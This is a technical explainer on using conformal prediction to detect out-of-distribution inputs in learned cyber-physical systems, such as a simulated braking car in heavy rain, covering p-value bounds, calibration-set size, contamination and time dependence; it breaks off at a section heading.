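# Conformal prediction for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in time-series and cyber-physical systems

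## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in physical systems

A cyber-physical system is a machine or physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as a car with automatic braking, a robot arm or an infusion pump. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. It can work well on inputs that resemble its training data and fail badly on others. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the probability distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

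Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising unfamiliar inputs while the system is running, early enough for something else to take over. Conformal prediction, a statistical method developed in the 1990s and 2000s, can turn almost any measure of how unusual an input is into an alarm with a known limit on how often it goes off for normal data. The limit holds without a model of how the data are distributed, but it requires exchangeability, roughly the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. Data from a moving machine tend to violate that assumption.

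### A braking system in heavy rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses a simple braking scenario built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travels at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the stopped car. A second learned component, the controller, uses that estimate and the moving car's speed to set the braking force, aiming to stop 1 to 3 metres short.

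The network's 8,160 training images all show dry weather or light rain, covering only 0 to 20 on the simulator's precipitation scale of 0 to 100. Within that range the network does well, with an average error of 0.54 metres on the training images and 0.56 metres on the test images. In one ordinary run, the car starts 97.56 metres from the obstacle and stops seven seconds later, 1.98 metres from it.

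In another run, the rain setting rises past 20 after two seconds. The error in the estimated distance climbs to almost 11 metres, several times the stopping margin, and the car hits the obstacle. The simulated rain is purely visual and doesn't affect the road's grip or the brakes, so the collision is due entirely to the error in the distance estimate.

Nothing in the system itself reveals the error, because the network outputs a single number and a wrong distance looks much like a right one. More testing would have helped only if somebody had thought to include heavy rain, and no test set covers everything a car will meet. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore want a monitor that runs alongside the network and raises an alarm that triggers a switch to a different controller or to a human.

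An OOD input can be harmless, however. The boundary at 20 is a convention of the experiment, and an image at 21 probably does little harm. In a separate test, Cai and Koutsoukos painted lines on the simulated road to misdirect a self-driving network. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The detector tests whether an input is unfamiliar and doesn't predict how the learned component will respond to it.

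### Detection as a hypothesis test

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be framed as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same distribution as the training data. The detector computes a nonconformity score, which is larger the stranger the input looks relative to the training data. It raises an alarm when the score is so large that it would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true.

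Cai and Koutsoukos give three explanations for an alarm. The input may be OOD. It may be a rare but legitimate member of the training distribution; in a run with ordinary weather, their monitor briefly registered a roadside speed-limit sign as unusual. Or the training data may not have been independent draws from a single distribution, as the test assumes. These cases cannot be distinguished from the alarm alone. The absence of an alarm does not show that an input is normal either, since failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove it.

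A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging in-distribution data, or make a missed detection by failing to flag OOD data. In a running system, detection delay also matters. This is the time between the change and the alarm, measured in the braking case as the number of camera frames between the precipitation setting passing 20 and the alarm. The camera delivers 20 frames a second, and at 97 km/h the car covers about 27 metres in that second, so a correct but slow detector may be of little use.

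The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging in-distribution data, and it means little without a unit. At 20 images a second, a rate of 5% per image allows an average of one false alarm every second. Cai and Koutsoukos count per run instead. They define a false positive as a run in which the rain never leaves the training range but the detector still raises an alarm. The per-image and per-run rates can be very different for the same detector.

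The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the false discovery rate as the fraction of investigation effort that is wasted. Suppose a car records 10,000 normal images and 10 OOD ones, and the detector catches all 10 while flagging 5% of the normal images. The false-alarm rate is 5% per image, but 500 of the 510 alarms, or about 98%, are false. Some papers abbreviate both quantities as FDR, so the abbreviation can be ambiguous.

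Most experiments also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold is loosened. The area equals the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

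The AUROC is convenient because it can be computed without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show which threshold to use. If 5% of normal images look stranger than every OOD image and the other 95% look less strange than any of them, the AUROC is high, at 0.95, but any threshold that catches even one OOD image also flags at least 5% of the normal ones. The AUROC also depends on which OOD inputs the experimenter chose, since a cloudburst is easier to detect than a shower slightly heavier than any in the training set.

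### Why a hand-set threshold carries no guarantee

The obvious way to build a detector is to set a cut-off on a number the network already produces. For classifiers, that number is usually the confidence. A classifier computes one value per class, converts the values into shares that sum to one, and reports the largest share as its confidence. The hope is that confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs.

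Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common kind, become highly confident far from the training data. These networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class value is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region, where the class values change at constant rates. Unless two classes share exactly the same rate, the gap between the largest class value and the others grows without limit. Because the class values are converted to shares using exponentials, the confidence tends to 1.

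The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to camera images, as Hein and colleagues point out. It does rule out any general principle that confidence falls with distance from the training data. They also show that confidence does fall this way in an older design, the radial basis function network, which spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes when an input is far from the training data. The problem therefore comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. The braking network outputs a distance, so it has no class confidence to threshold.

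The other popular choice is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If it is trained only on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and strange ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points far from its training data, so a detector based on reconstruction error can miss them. In the linear case, let the columns of a matrix V be the d orthonormal directions that the autoencoder keeps, so that it reconstructs a row vector x as xVVᵀ. Take any point a = cVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity, aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a, and the error is zero. The vector c can have any length, so a can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. For example, if the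 normal data lie near the origin on the line y = x and the autoencoder keeps that direction, it reconstructs the point (1000, 1000) with zero error.

Nonlinear autoencoders can also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with low error. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They then looked for pairs of numbers that gave a low reconstruction error and decoded one pair into an image. The image shares some features with the training digits but resembles none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47.

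This image came from a deliberate search, and a car's camera might never produce anything comparable. With other random seeds or other digits, the problem was sometimes hard to find, and the troublesome regions could vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. This inconsistency is also a problem, because someone who has only normal data cannot judge in advance whether a particular network will fail. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) describes the conditions under which reconstruction error is reliable as still insufficiently understood.

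These results concern missed detections, but a hand-set threshold also leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. An engineer who decides to flag every image with an error above 10 cannot tell from that number how many normal images will exceed it. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that practitioners often choose such thresholds by intuition or by looking at plots, and learn the false-alarm rate only after deployment. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores tends to flag more than 5% of new normal images, because the network was trained on the images behind those scores and usually makes smaller errors on them than on new images from the same distribution.

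Conformal calibration corrects the threshold but does not change the score. The odd digit with an error of 0.014 would therefore also pass a conformal detector and would look exceptionally normal.

### Training set, calibration set, live input

The fix is to hold some normal (in-distribution) data out of training. The detector learns how to compute a score from the training set, then uses that fixed rule to score the held-out data, called the calibration set. This gives a list of the scores that normal inputs receive when the network was not trained on them. The detector scores the live input by the same rule and compares the result with the list.

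In the braking case, Cai and Koutsoukos reused the 8,160 training images to train their monitor and collected another 2,040 under the same range of conditions for calibration. They computed and sorted the calibration scores in advance, so while the car drives, the monitor only has to score each new image and find its place in the list. The conformal p-value is, up to a small correction, the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level ε, such as 0.05. If the live image and the calibration images are exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm on that image is at most ε.

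The guarantee comes from this procedure, not from the detector inside it. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that any kind of network will work, and that an engineer can calibrate one already in service with a fresh set of normal data. What the monitor flags then depends heavily on that set. It would treat light rain as suspicious if the set contained no rain, and would fail to flag cloudbursts if the set included them.

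### From handwritten digits to ships

Conformal prediction began as a way to measure how far to trust each of a classifier's predictions, and was later used to raise alarms. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005), in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, trace it to discussions between Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and the visiting Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. The discussions were mainly about Vapnik's support vector machines, a type of classifier, and led to the idea that such a machine's inner workings could provide this measure.

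Conformal prediction was developed because learning theory offered little information about how reliable actual predictions were. For a standard set of handwritten digits, the theoretical upper bounds on the probability of error were typically greater than 1. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels, such as "4 or 9", and the probability that this set omits the true label is at most a chosen value. To build the set, it pairs the new image with each possible label in turn and keeps the labels that make the pair resemble the earlier examples.

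The user chooses the measure of resemblance. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, emphasise that under exchangeability the error rate holds for any data distribution and any measure, and that a poor measure only makes the prediction sets larger and less informative. In detection, a poor measure leads to missed detections.

Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, at the University of Skövde in Sweden, compared new examples with earlier ones without using labels, and treated an example as anomalous if it did not resemble the earlier ones. They first applied this method to ships, in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). Coastal surveillance produces far more tracks than people can watch, and an unexpected stop, a departure from the usual route or travel against the direction of traffic may indicate smuggling,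 piracy or an imminent grounding.

*Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2011) scored each trajectory by its distance to its nearest neighbours among earlier ones. The Hausdorff distance between two paths is roughly the largest distance from any point on one to the nearest point on the other. On two public data sets, the method caught most of the labelled anomalies with few false alarms and without parameter tuning. *Online Learning and Sequential Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2014) extended the tests to four labelled data sets, where the method was competitive with an established algorithm for finding unusual stretches in time series.

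Comparing whole paths by distance can miss a short detour on a long voyage. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, therefore proposed sliding a window along the track, comparing each piece with nearby pieces of other tracks, and scoring the whole track by its most anomalous piece. This maximum score cannot fall as the voyage continues, so with a fixed set of reference scores, any alarm raised along the way would also be raised for the finished track. The detector can therefore check the ship continuously without pushing the false-alarm rate per trajectory above ε. This version of the score uses the shape and direction of a path but not the speed, so it would miss a ship travelling unusually fast along a normal route.

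The original conformal anomaly detector was slow because it rescored every trajectory each time a new one arrived. It compared each trajectory with all the others and flagged the new one if its score ranked among the most extreme, so the work per arrival grew as trajectories accumulated. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) introduced the inductive form, which scores a separate calibration set once in advance. Vovk and his co-authors had already described the same shortcut for prediction. On real vessel tracks, the share of trajectories flagged matched the chosen level, but the tracks had no labels, so the test could not show how many real anomalies the detector missed.

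Later detectors for learned components build on the inductive form. Cai and Koutsoukos kept its calibration step but replaced the nearest-neighbour score with neural networks that compute a score directly, which avoids storing the training images in the car. They also treated each camera frame as one example, whereas the ship work had used an entire voyage. Separate voyages may be close to independent of one another, but each frame in the braking system is taken a twentieth of a second after one that looks almost identical.

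## The conformal p-value and its bound on false alarms

The bound on false alarms is easiest to understand when an engineer has held out a set of normal inputs for calibration, one live input arrives, and the order of all these inputs carries no information. Consecutive camera frames from a moving car are nearly identical, so the bound may not hold for them.

Call the calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and the live score s. The conformal p-value is

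p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if p ≤ ε, where the engineer has fixed ε beforehand. If there are 99 calibration scores and three of them are at least as large as the live one, p is 4/100, and a detector set to ε = 0.05 raises an alarm. For a normal live input, the probability of an alarm is at most ε.

The p-value gives only the position of an input's score among normal scores. It is not the probability that the input is normal, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are and on the scores they tend to get. The formula for the p-value uses neither.

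### Why the bound holds

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

The scoring rule must also treat the live input and the calibration inputs alike. It does if the engineer fitted it only on the training set. Each score is then the same fixed function of its own input, so exchangeable inputs give exchangeable scores.

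Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 scores, including the live one, from largest to smallest. Exactly one score holds any given rank r. Under exchangeability each of the n + 1 scores has the same chance of being that one, and the chances add up to 1, so the live score holds rank r with probability 1/(n + 1). A live score of rank r has r − 1 calibration scores above it, which makes p equal to r/(n + 1). The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The detector raises an alarm for every rank up to ε(n + 1). There are ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ such ranks, where the half-brackets mean rounding down, so the false-alarm rate per input is

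⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

Ties between scores can only lower this rate. Let m = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, and call a score extreme if at most m of the n + 1 scores, counting itself, are at least as large as it is. The detector raises an alarm exactly when the live score is extreme. At most m scores can be extreme, because every extreme score is at least as large as the smallest extreme score, and by definition at most m scores are that large. The expected number of extreme scores is therefore also at most m. This expected number is the sum of the n + 1 scores' probabilities of being extreme, which are all equal, so each probability is at most m/(n + 1).

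Many ties can make a detector raise far fewer alarms than the engineer intended. If a score has a maximum value and the ten largest of 100 scores all equal it, each of the ten gets a p-value of 0.10, and none can raise an alarm at the 5% level. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, note that adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties. Without ties, the false-alarm rate cannot fall more than 1/(n + 1) below ε.

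### The same rule as a prediction region

With 99 calibration scores and ε = 0.05, the detector raises an alarm when at most four calibration scores are at least as large as the live score. This is the same as the live score exceeding the fifth-largest calibration score, so the monitor can store that one number and compare each new score with it. If there are no ties, a normal input triggers an alarm with probability exactly 5/100.

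In general, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up. Inputs that score no higher than the threshold form a region, and an alarm means that the input lies outside it. A new normal input falls inside the region with probability at least 1 − ε, which is the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction applied to whole inputs instead of labels.

The usual version for a network that outputs a number uses the size of the network's error as the score. The region is then an interval around each prediction that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − ε. For the braking network, the interval would be a range of distances to the stopped car. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that such an interval has the same width for every input, so it would not indicate that an image is strange. A detector needs a score that depends on the image itself.

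Small choices change the exact false alarm rate. With 98 calibration scores instead of 99, it drops from 5% to 4/99, or about 4.0%. Some detectors raise an alarm only if p is strictly below ε, which also gives 4% with 99 scores.

### Small calibration sets and the missing "+1"

With n calibration scores, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), its value when the live score exceeds every calibration score. For n = 13, that minimum is 1/14, or about 0.071, so a detector set to ε = 0.05 can never raise an alarm, and its region contains every possible input. An alarm requires at least 19 calibration scores at ε = 0.05, 99 at ε = 0.01 and 999 at ε = 0.001.

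Bashari and colleagues encountered this limit in their image experiments. One of their detectors used a clean calibration set of at most 50 images, so its smallest p-value was about 1/51. At ε = 0.01 it detected nothing. At ε = 0.03 it could raise an alarm only for an image that scored higher than every calibration image. This should happen for about 2% of normal images, and the measured false-alarm rate was also about 2%.

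Randomisation formally removes this limit. A smoothed p-value replaces each possible value with one drawn at random from the step below it. With 13 calibration scores, a live score larger than all of them would then set off an alarm 70% of the time, which brings the false-alarm rate to exactly 5%. But even the most extreme input possible would be missed 30% of the time, purely by chance. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) compares calibration sets of 50 and 500 scores and concludes that smoothing may not fully restore the detection power lost with a small set.

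Cai and Koutsoukos define the p-value without the "+1", as the share of calibration scores at least as large as the live score, and flag an input if this share is below ε. A live score larger than all the calibration scores then gets a p-value of zero. With 13 calibration scores, a normal input has the largest score with probability 1/14, so the detector flags 7.1% of normal inputs instead of the nominal 5%. The "+1" prevents this by counting the live score as one of the scores being ranked.

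The table compares the two definitions when scores are exchangeable and have no ties. Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images in the braking experiment and 127 in the experiment with painted lines.

| Calibration scores | With "+1", ε = 5% | Without, ε = 5% | With "+1", ε = 0.1% | Without, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 7.1% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 99 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 127 | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.78% |
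| 2,040 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

At 5%, omitting the "+1" hardly matters for either of their calibration sets. It matters when ε is small compared with 1/n, because the version without the "+1" still raises alarms at a level that the calibration set is too small to support. It can also give a p-value of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, and some later calculations take that logarithm. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), a time-series detector that takes logarithms of p-values, keeps the "+1".

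Statisticians also left out the "+1" in permutation tests, which compare a data set with random reshufflings of itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that this was common for much of the late 20th century, when statisticians often treated the result as an estimate of the p-value over all possible reshufflings. Phipson and Smyth showed in 2010 that leaving out the "+1" can push the false positive rate far above its nominal level.

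### One calibration set and the average over many

The 5% in the example is an average over random draws of both the live input and the calibration set. Such a guarantee is called marginal. However, an engineer usually calibrates once, which fixes the threshold. The deployed detector's false-alarm rate is then the share of normal inputs that score above that threshold. This rate could be 3% or 8%, and it stays at that value until the calibration set is changed.

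*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives how this rate varies. The derivation assumes that the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. It replaces each score with the share of normal inputs that score lower, so a score higher than 80% of them becomes 0.8. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 99 of them divide that interval into 100 gaps, each with an average length of 1/100. The false-alarm rate is the distance from the fifth-largest share to 1, which covers five gaps and therefore averages 5%.

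With n = 99 calibration points and ε = 0.05, the false-alarm rate per input varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 101), or about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets of this size give a rate above 5%, nearly one in ten give a rate above 8%, and one in forty give a rate above 10%, twice the nominal level. For other values of n and ε, the distribution is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋.

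Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the marginal guarantee holds on average across many researchers with different data sets, so a researcher who has paid for one expensive data set may still get a higher false-alarm rate. They show that the spread of this rate, relative to its size, is roughly proportional to 1/√(nε) for n calibration points, so a stricter ε needs a larger calibration set to be equally dependable. With 1,600 calibration points, a rate above 12% is very unlikely at a nominal 10%, but a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible at a nominal 1%.

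If the 2,040 images in the braking case were independent, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate would be about 0.5 points at ε = 5% and 0.2 points at ε = 1%, where it is about a fifth of the rate. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* reports that the variation between calibration sets remains when the p-values are smoothed, and that only a larger set reduces it.

Large calibration sets need no correction for this. Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that the inductive method controls the error rate for the particular calibration set in use, up to a margin that depends on the set's size. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) summarises the result as a vanishingly small probability of an error rate significantly above the nominal one. With 99 scores, however, the Beta distribution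 shows that the probability of an error rate as high as 8% is not vanishingly small.

### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

An engineer who wants a calibration-conditional guarantee can choose a stricter cut-off. For a single ε fixed in advance, the engineer can calculate this cut-off directly from the Beta distribution, and *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) uses the distribution this way for prediction sets. Suppose the false-alarm rate should stay below 5% per input for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, the detector may raise an alarm only if p ≤ 0.02, which means the live score exceeds the second-largest calibration score. This cut-off keeps the rate below 5% for 96% of calibration sets, whereas a cut-off of 0.03 would do so for only 88%.

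The lower cut-off reduces the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the detector also misses some OOD inputs that the original rule would have caught. More calibration data make the correction smaller. With 999 scores, the cut-off only has to drop from 0.05 to 0.041.

Bates and colleagues wanted corrected p-values that are valid at every cut-off ε at once, because procedures for testing many inputs choose their cut-off after seeing the p-values. They replace each possible p-value i/(n + 1) with a larger number bᵢ. The unknown false-alarm rate at a cut-off of i/(n + 1) behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. If the i-th smallest number is at most bᵢ for every i, the corrected p-values are valid at all cut-offs. They choose the bᵢ so that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the share of calibration sets for which the engineer will accept the guarantee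 failing.

The several ways to choose the bᵢ differ mainly in how they treat small p-values, which set off alarms. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a standard statistical bound adds about 0.039 to every p-value, so an alarm at 1% becomes impossible. A version based on the Simes inequality raises the smallest p-value only from 0.001 to 0.0046, and it raises 0.025 to 0.0377. Its weakness is that, however large the calibration set, a single test at a nominal 5% behaves like an uncorrected test at no more than about 3.75%. Bates and colleagues therefore also combine the Simes version with one designed for large samples, using simulation to find a combination that keeps the guarantee.

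They measured how the correction affects detection on public data sets, with δ = 0.1 and a procedure set to hold the false discovery rate at 20%. On average, the correction reduced the share of outliers caught from 68% to 61% for credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% for handwritten digits. On the shuttle data, where the outliers are easy to separate, the share stayed at 98%. The correction therefore loses few detections when the score is good or the calibration set is large, but it can lose most of them when neither is true.

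### What a low false-alarm rate leaves out

The proof of the bound does not depend on how well the score separates OOD inputs from normal ones. A detector that gives each image a random score satisfies the bound, but at ε = 0.05 it flags 5% of OOD images as well as 5% of normal ones. A score that tends to be lower for OOD images detects even fewer of them and still satisfies the bound. Experiments with OOD data are therefore needed to show that a detector can identify OOD inputs.

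The bound also holds only on average over all normal conditions. Suppose 5% of normal driving takes place at night and night images always get the highest scores. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per image could then flag nearly every image at night and almost none by day. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* shows that, for prediction, the inductive conformal method needs no change to control errors for a given calibration set but has to be modified to control them for a given type of example.

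A low false alarm rate per frame can still produce many false alarms when there are many frames. At 20 frames a second, a camera delivers 72,000 frames an hour, so ε = 0.01 per frame allows up to 720 expected false alarms an hour, and up to 1.4 on average in the seven-second braking run. The expected number does not depend on whether the alarms are independent, although in practice they may come in bursts, for example while the car passes an unusual sign. Cai and Koutsoukos concluded that a detector based on single p-values would be too sensitive to use, and they combine several before raising an alarm.

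Reducing false alarms to an average of one an hour by lowering ε alone would require ε = 1/72,000, and at least 71,999 calibration scores before any alarm is possible. The false alarm rate also depends on which calibration set is drawn, since every frame is compared with the same set. With 2,040 independent calibration images and ε = 0.01, the expected number of false alarms an hour would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 160.

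### Outliers in the calibration set

So far we have assumed that the calibration set contains only normal data, but this is hard to ensure with thousands of recorded images. A few frames of heavy rain may slip into a set that is supposed to cover only light rain. These outliers usually make a detector raise too few alarms, because they tend to have high scores, which increase the p-values of later inputs.

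Suppose 10 of 99 calibration inputs are outliers and score higher than any normal input. A normal live input then has a p-value of at least 11/100 and never sets off an alarm at the 5% level. A live outlier of the same kind sets off an alarm only if its score is among the five highest of the eleven outliers (itself and the ten in the calibration set), which happens with probability 5/11. If the calibration set contained only normal inputs, the detector would catch every such outlier.

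Bashari and colleagues put this into a formula. Let the calibration set contain n₀ normal inputs and n₁ outliers, and let G be the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate per input is then at most

ε − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − ε − G).

If most of the outliers score above the threshold, G is small and the rate falls below ε. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. If outliers replace some members of a clean calibration set and score at least as high as the members they replace, every p-value stays the same or rises, so the number of false alarms cannot increase.

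The argument fails if the outliers have low scores, which can happen if someone planted them deliberately or if the training data contained similar outliers and the network learned to treat them as normal. Such outliers enlarge the calibration set without adding any high scores. At worst, all of them fall below the threshold, so G is 1 and the bound is ε × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). With 10 outliers among 99 calibration inputs, a nominal 5% becomes at most 5.6%, so for small amounts of contamination, missed detections are the larger worry.

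Bashari and colleagues found the same in experiments on nine data sets, six of them image data sets, with the training and calibration data contaminated at the same rate. On the image data with ε = 0.01, the average false-alarm rate per image was 0.8% with 1% contamination and 0.4% with 5%. At 5% contamination, a clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the number of outliers caught.

Deleting the highest calibration scores can remove outliers, but it also removes some scores from normal inputs, which makes the threshold too low. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many scores as there were outliers, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6% at a nominal 1%, again with 5% contamination. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trims the top 2% of calibration scores and gives a weaker bound of ε + 0.04, assuming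 that no more than 2% of the data are anomalous. This raises the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 9% for ε = 0.05, and from 1% to 5% for ε = 0.01.

Bashari and colleagues propose having a person inspect the 50 highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove only the confirmed outliers. This kept the false-alarm rate at or below about 1% on the image data. With 1% contamination, the method caught as many outliers as a clean calibration set would have. With 5% contamination, 50 inspections were too few to find all the outliers in the calibration set, so the method caught only 79% more outliers than the untreated set, compared with 96% more for a clean one.

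## Exchangeability and dependence over time

The bound on false alarms requires exchangeable inputs. Frames from a moving car are not exchangeable, because someone could recover their order from the distance to the car ahead. How much this weakens the bound depends on where the dependence lies.

### Exchangeable, independent and stationary

Two inputs are independent if one carries no information about the other, but exchangeable inputs can be strongly dependent. Suppose a technician remounts a camera before each drive, at a slightly different angle each time, and every frame's score is a constant set by the angle plus independent noise. One score then helps predict the next, but swapping two frames from the same drive doesn't change the joint distribution of the scores, because the angle affects both frames equally. If a detector is calibrated on the first half of a drive, its bound on the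 false-alarm rate still holds in the second half. The bound fails on the next drive because the angle is different. If the angle affects scores much more than the noise does, a normal frame from the next drive scores higher than every calibration frame nearly half the time.

A series is stationary if a stretch of it has the same joint distribution wherever the stretch begins. Every exchangeable series is stationary, but many stationary series are not exchangeable. For example, the temperature of an engine in steady use may be stationary, but neighbouring readings are similar, so shuffling them would turn a smooth curve into a jagged one.

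An engineer can test for exchangeability by measuring how similar neighbouring scores are, then shuffling the scores many times and measuring again after each shuffle. *DOMIC* (2026) shows that this test is exact for any such measure, but that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single recording. A process that always produced that recording in that order would not be exchangeable, and the recording alone could not rule it out.

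### What each kind of dependence damages

When an engineer records a few runs and cuts each one into many windows, the windows in the calibration set depend on one another. Even if the live run is independent of the recorded runs, the set then holds less information than the same number of independent windows would. The false-alarm rate varies more from one calibration set to another, and its average can rise above ε.

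Calibration and live data are dependent when both come from the same recording. This directly undermines the average bound, because the proof requires each of the n + 1 scores to be equally likely to hold any given rank. When neighbouring scores are similar, high scores usually cluster. The live score comes last, so it has neighbours on only one side and fewer similar scores that could outrank it. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated a series in which each error was the sum of the current random shock and the t shocks before it. Prediction sets with a 90% coverage target fell below 90% whenever t was above zero, and the shortfall looked proportional to t/n.

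When successive live inputs depend on each other, the bound still holds for each input, but statements about several inputs together become less reliable. If all the windows in a run get nearly the same score, a false-alarm rate of 5% per window can mean that one normal run in 20 sets off the alarm almost continuously while the other 19 stay silent. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that sharing a calibration set across inputs adds more dependence. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that extending their guarantee to a sequence of inputs would require a new calibration set for each input, but they reuse a fixed set because using new ones is too slow for real-time use.

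Drift is a change in what counts as normal, for example when a lens gathers dust or a motor wears. The calibration scores then come from the wrong distribution, and collecting more of them under the old conditions doesn't help. If normal scores rise far enough, the false-alarm rate can approach 100%. The remedies below all assume no drift. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) treats methods for drifting data, such as thresholds that adapt as data arrive, as a separate line of work.

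### 34 traces cut into 862 windows

In one experiment, Kaur and colleagues calibrated on 34 traces of cars driving without skidding. They used every overlapping window, which gave about 862 calibration scores, or roughly 25 per trace. If the windows are 16 frames long and start one frame apart, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames.

The 862 calibration scores could be anything from fully independent to identical within each trace, in which case the set carries only as much information as 34 points. At ε = 0.05, the detector raises an alarm if at most 42 calibration scores are at least as large as the live one. If scores are identical within each trace, it raises an alarm when at most one trace scores at least as high as the live window. For a normal window from a new trace, this happens with probability 2/35, or 5.7%.

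The average rises slightly above 5% because the "+1" in the p-value counts the live trace as a single window, while each calibration trace counts as about 25. The effect is larger at ε = 0.01, where the detector raises an alarm whenever the live window outscores all 34 calibration traces. This happens for 1/35 of normal windows, or 2.9%.

The spread changes much more. The table uses the Beta distribution from the previous section and adds the case where the engineer keeps only one window per trace. All rates are per window at ε = 0.05.

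| Calibration scores | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation between calibration sets | Range covering 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 862 independent windows | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.6% to 6.5% |
| 862 windows, identical within each trace | 5.7% | 3.9 points | 0.7% to 15% |
| One window from each of 34 traces | 2.9% | 2.8 points | 0.1% to 10% |

With 862 independent windows, a false-alarm rate above 10% would be practically impossible, but if windows within a trace have similar scores, about 13% of calibration sets produce a rate that high.

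Real traces lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates the equivalent number of independent windows by dividing the number of windows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of windows per trace and ρ is the correlation between two windows of the same trace in whether they exceed the threshold. The 862 windows are equivalent to about 250 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to about 65 if ρ is 0.5.

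Kaur and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random splits of their 48 normal traces, using 34 for calibration and 14 for testing. The average false-alarm rate matched ε for values from 0.05 to 0.5. However, five splits give little information about how much the rate varies between splits, and 14 test traces are too few to distinguish 5.7% from 5%.

### One random window per trace

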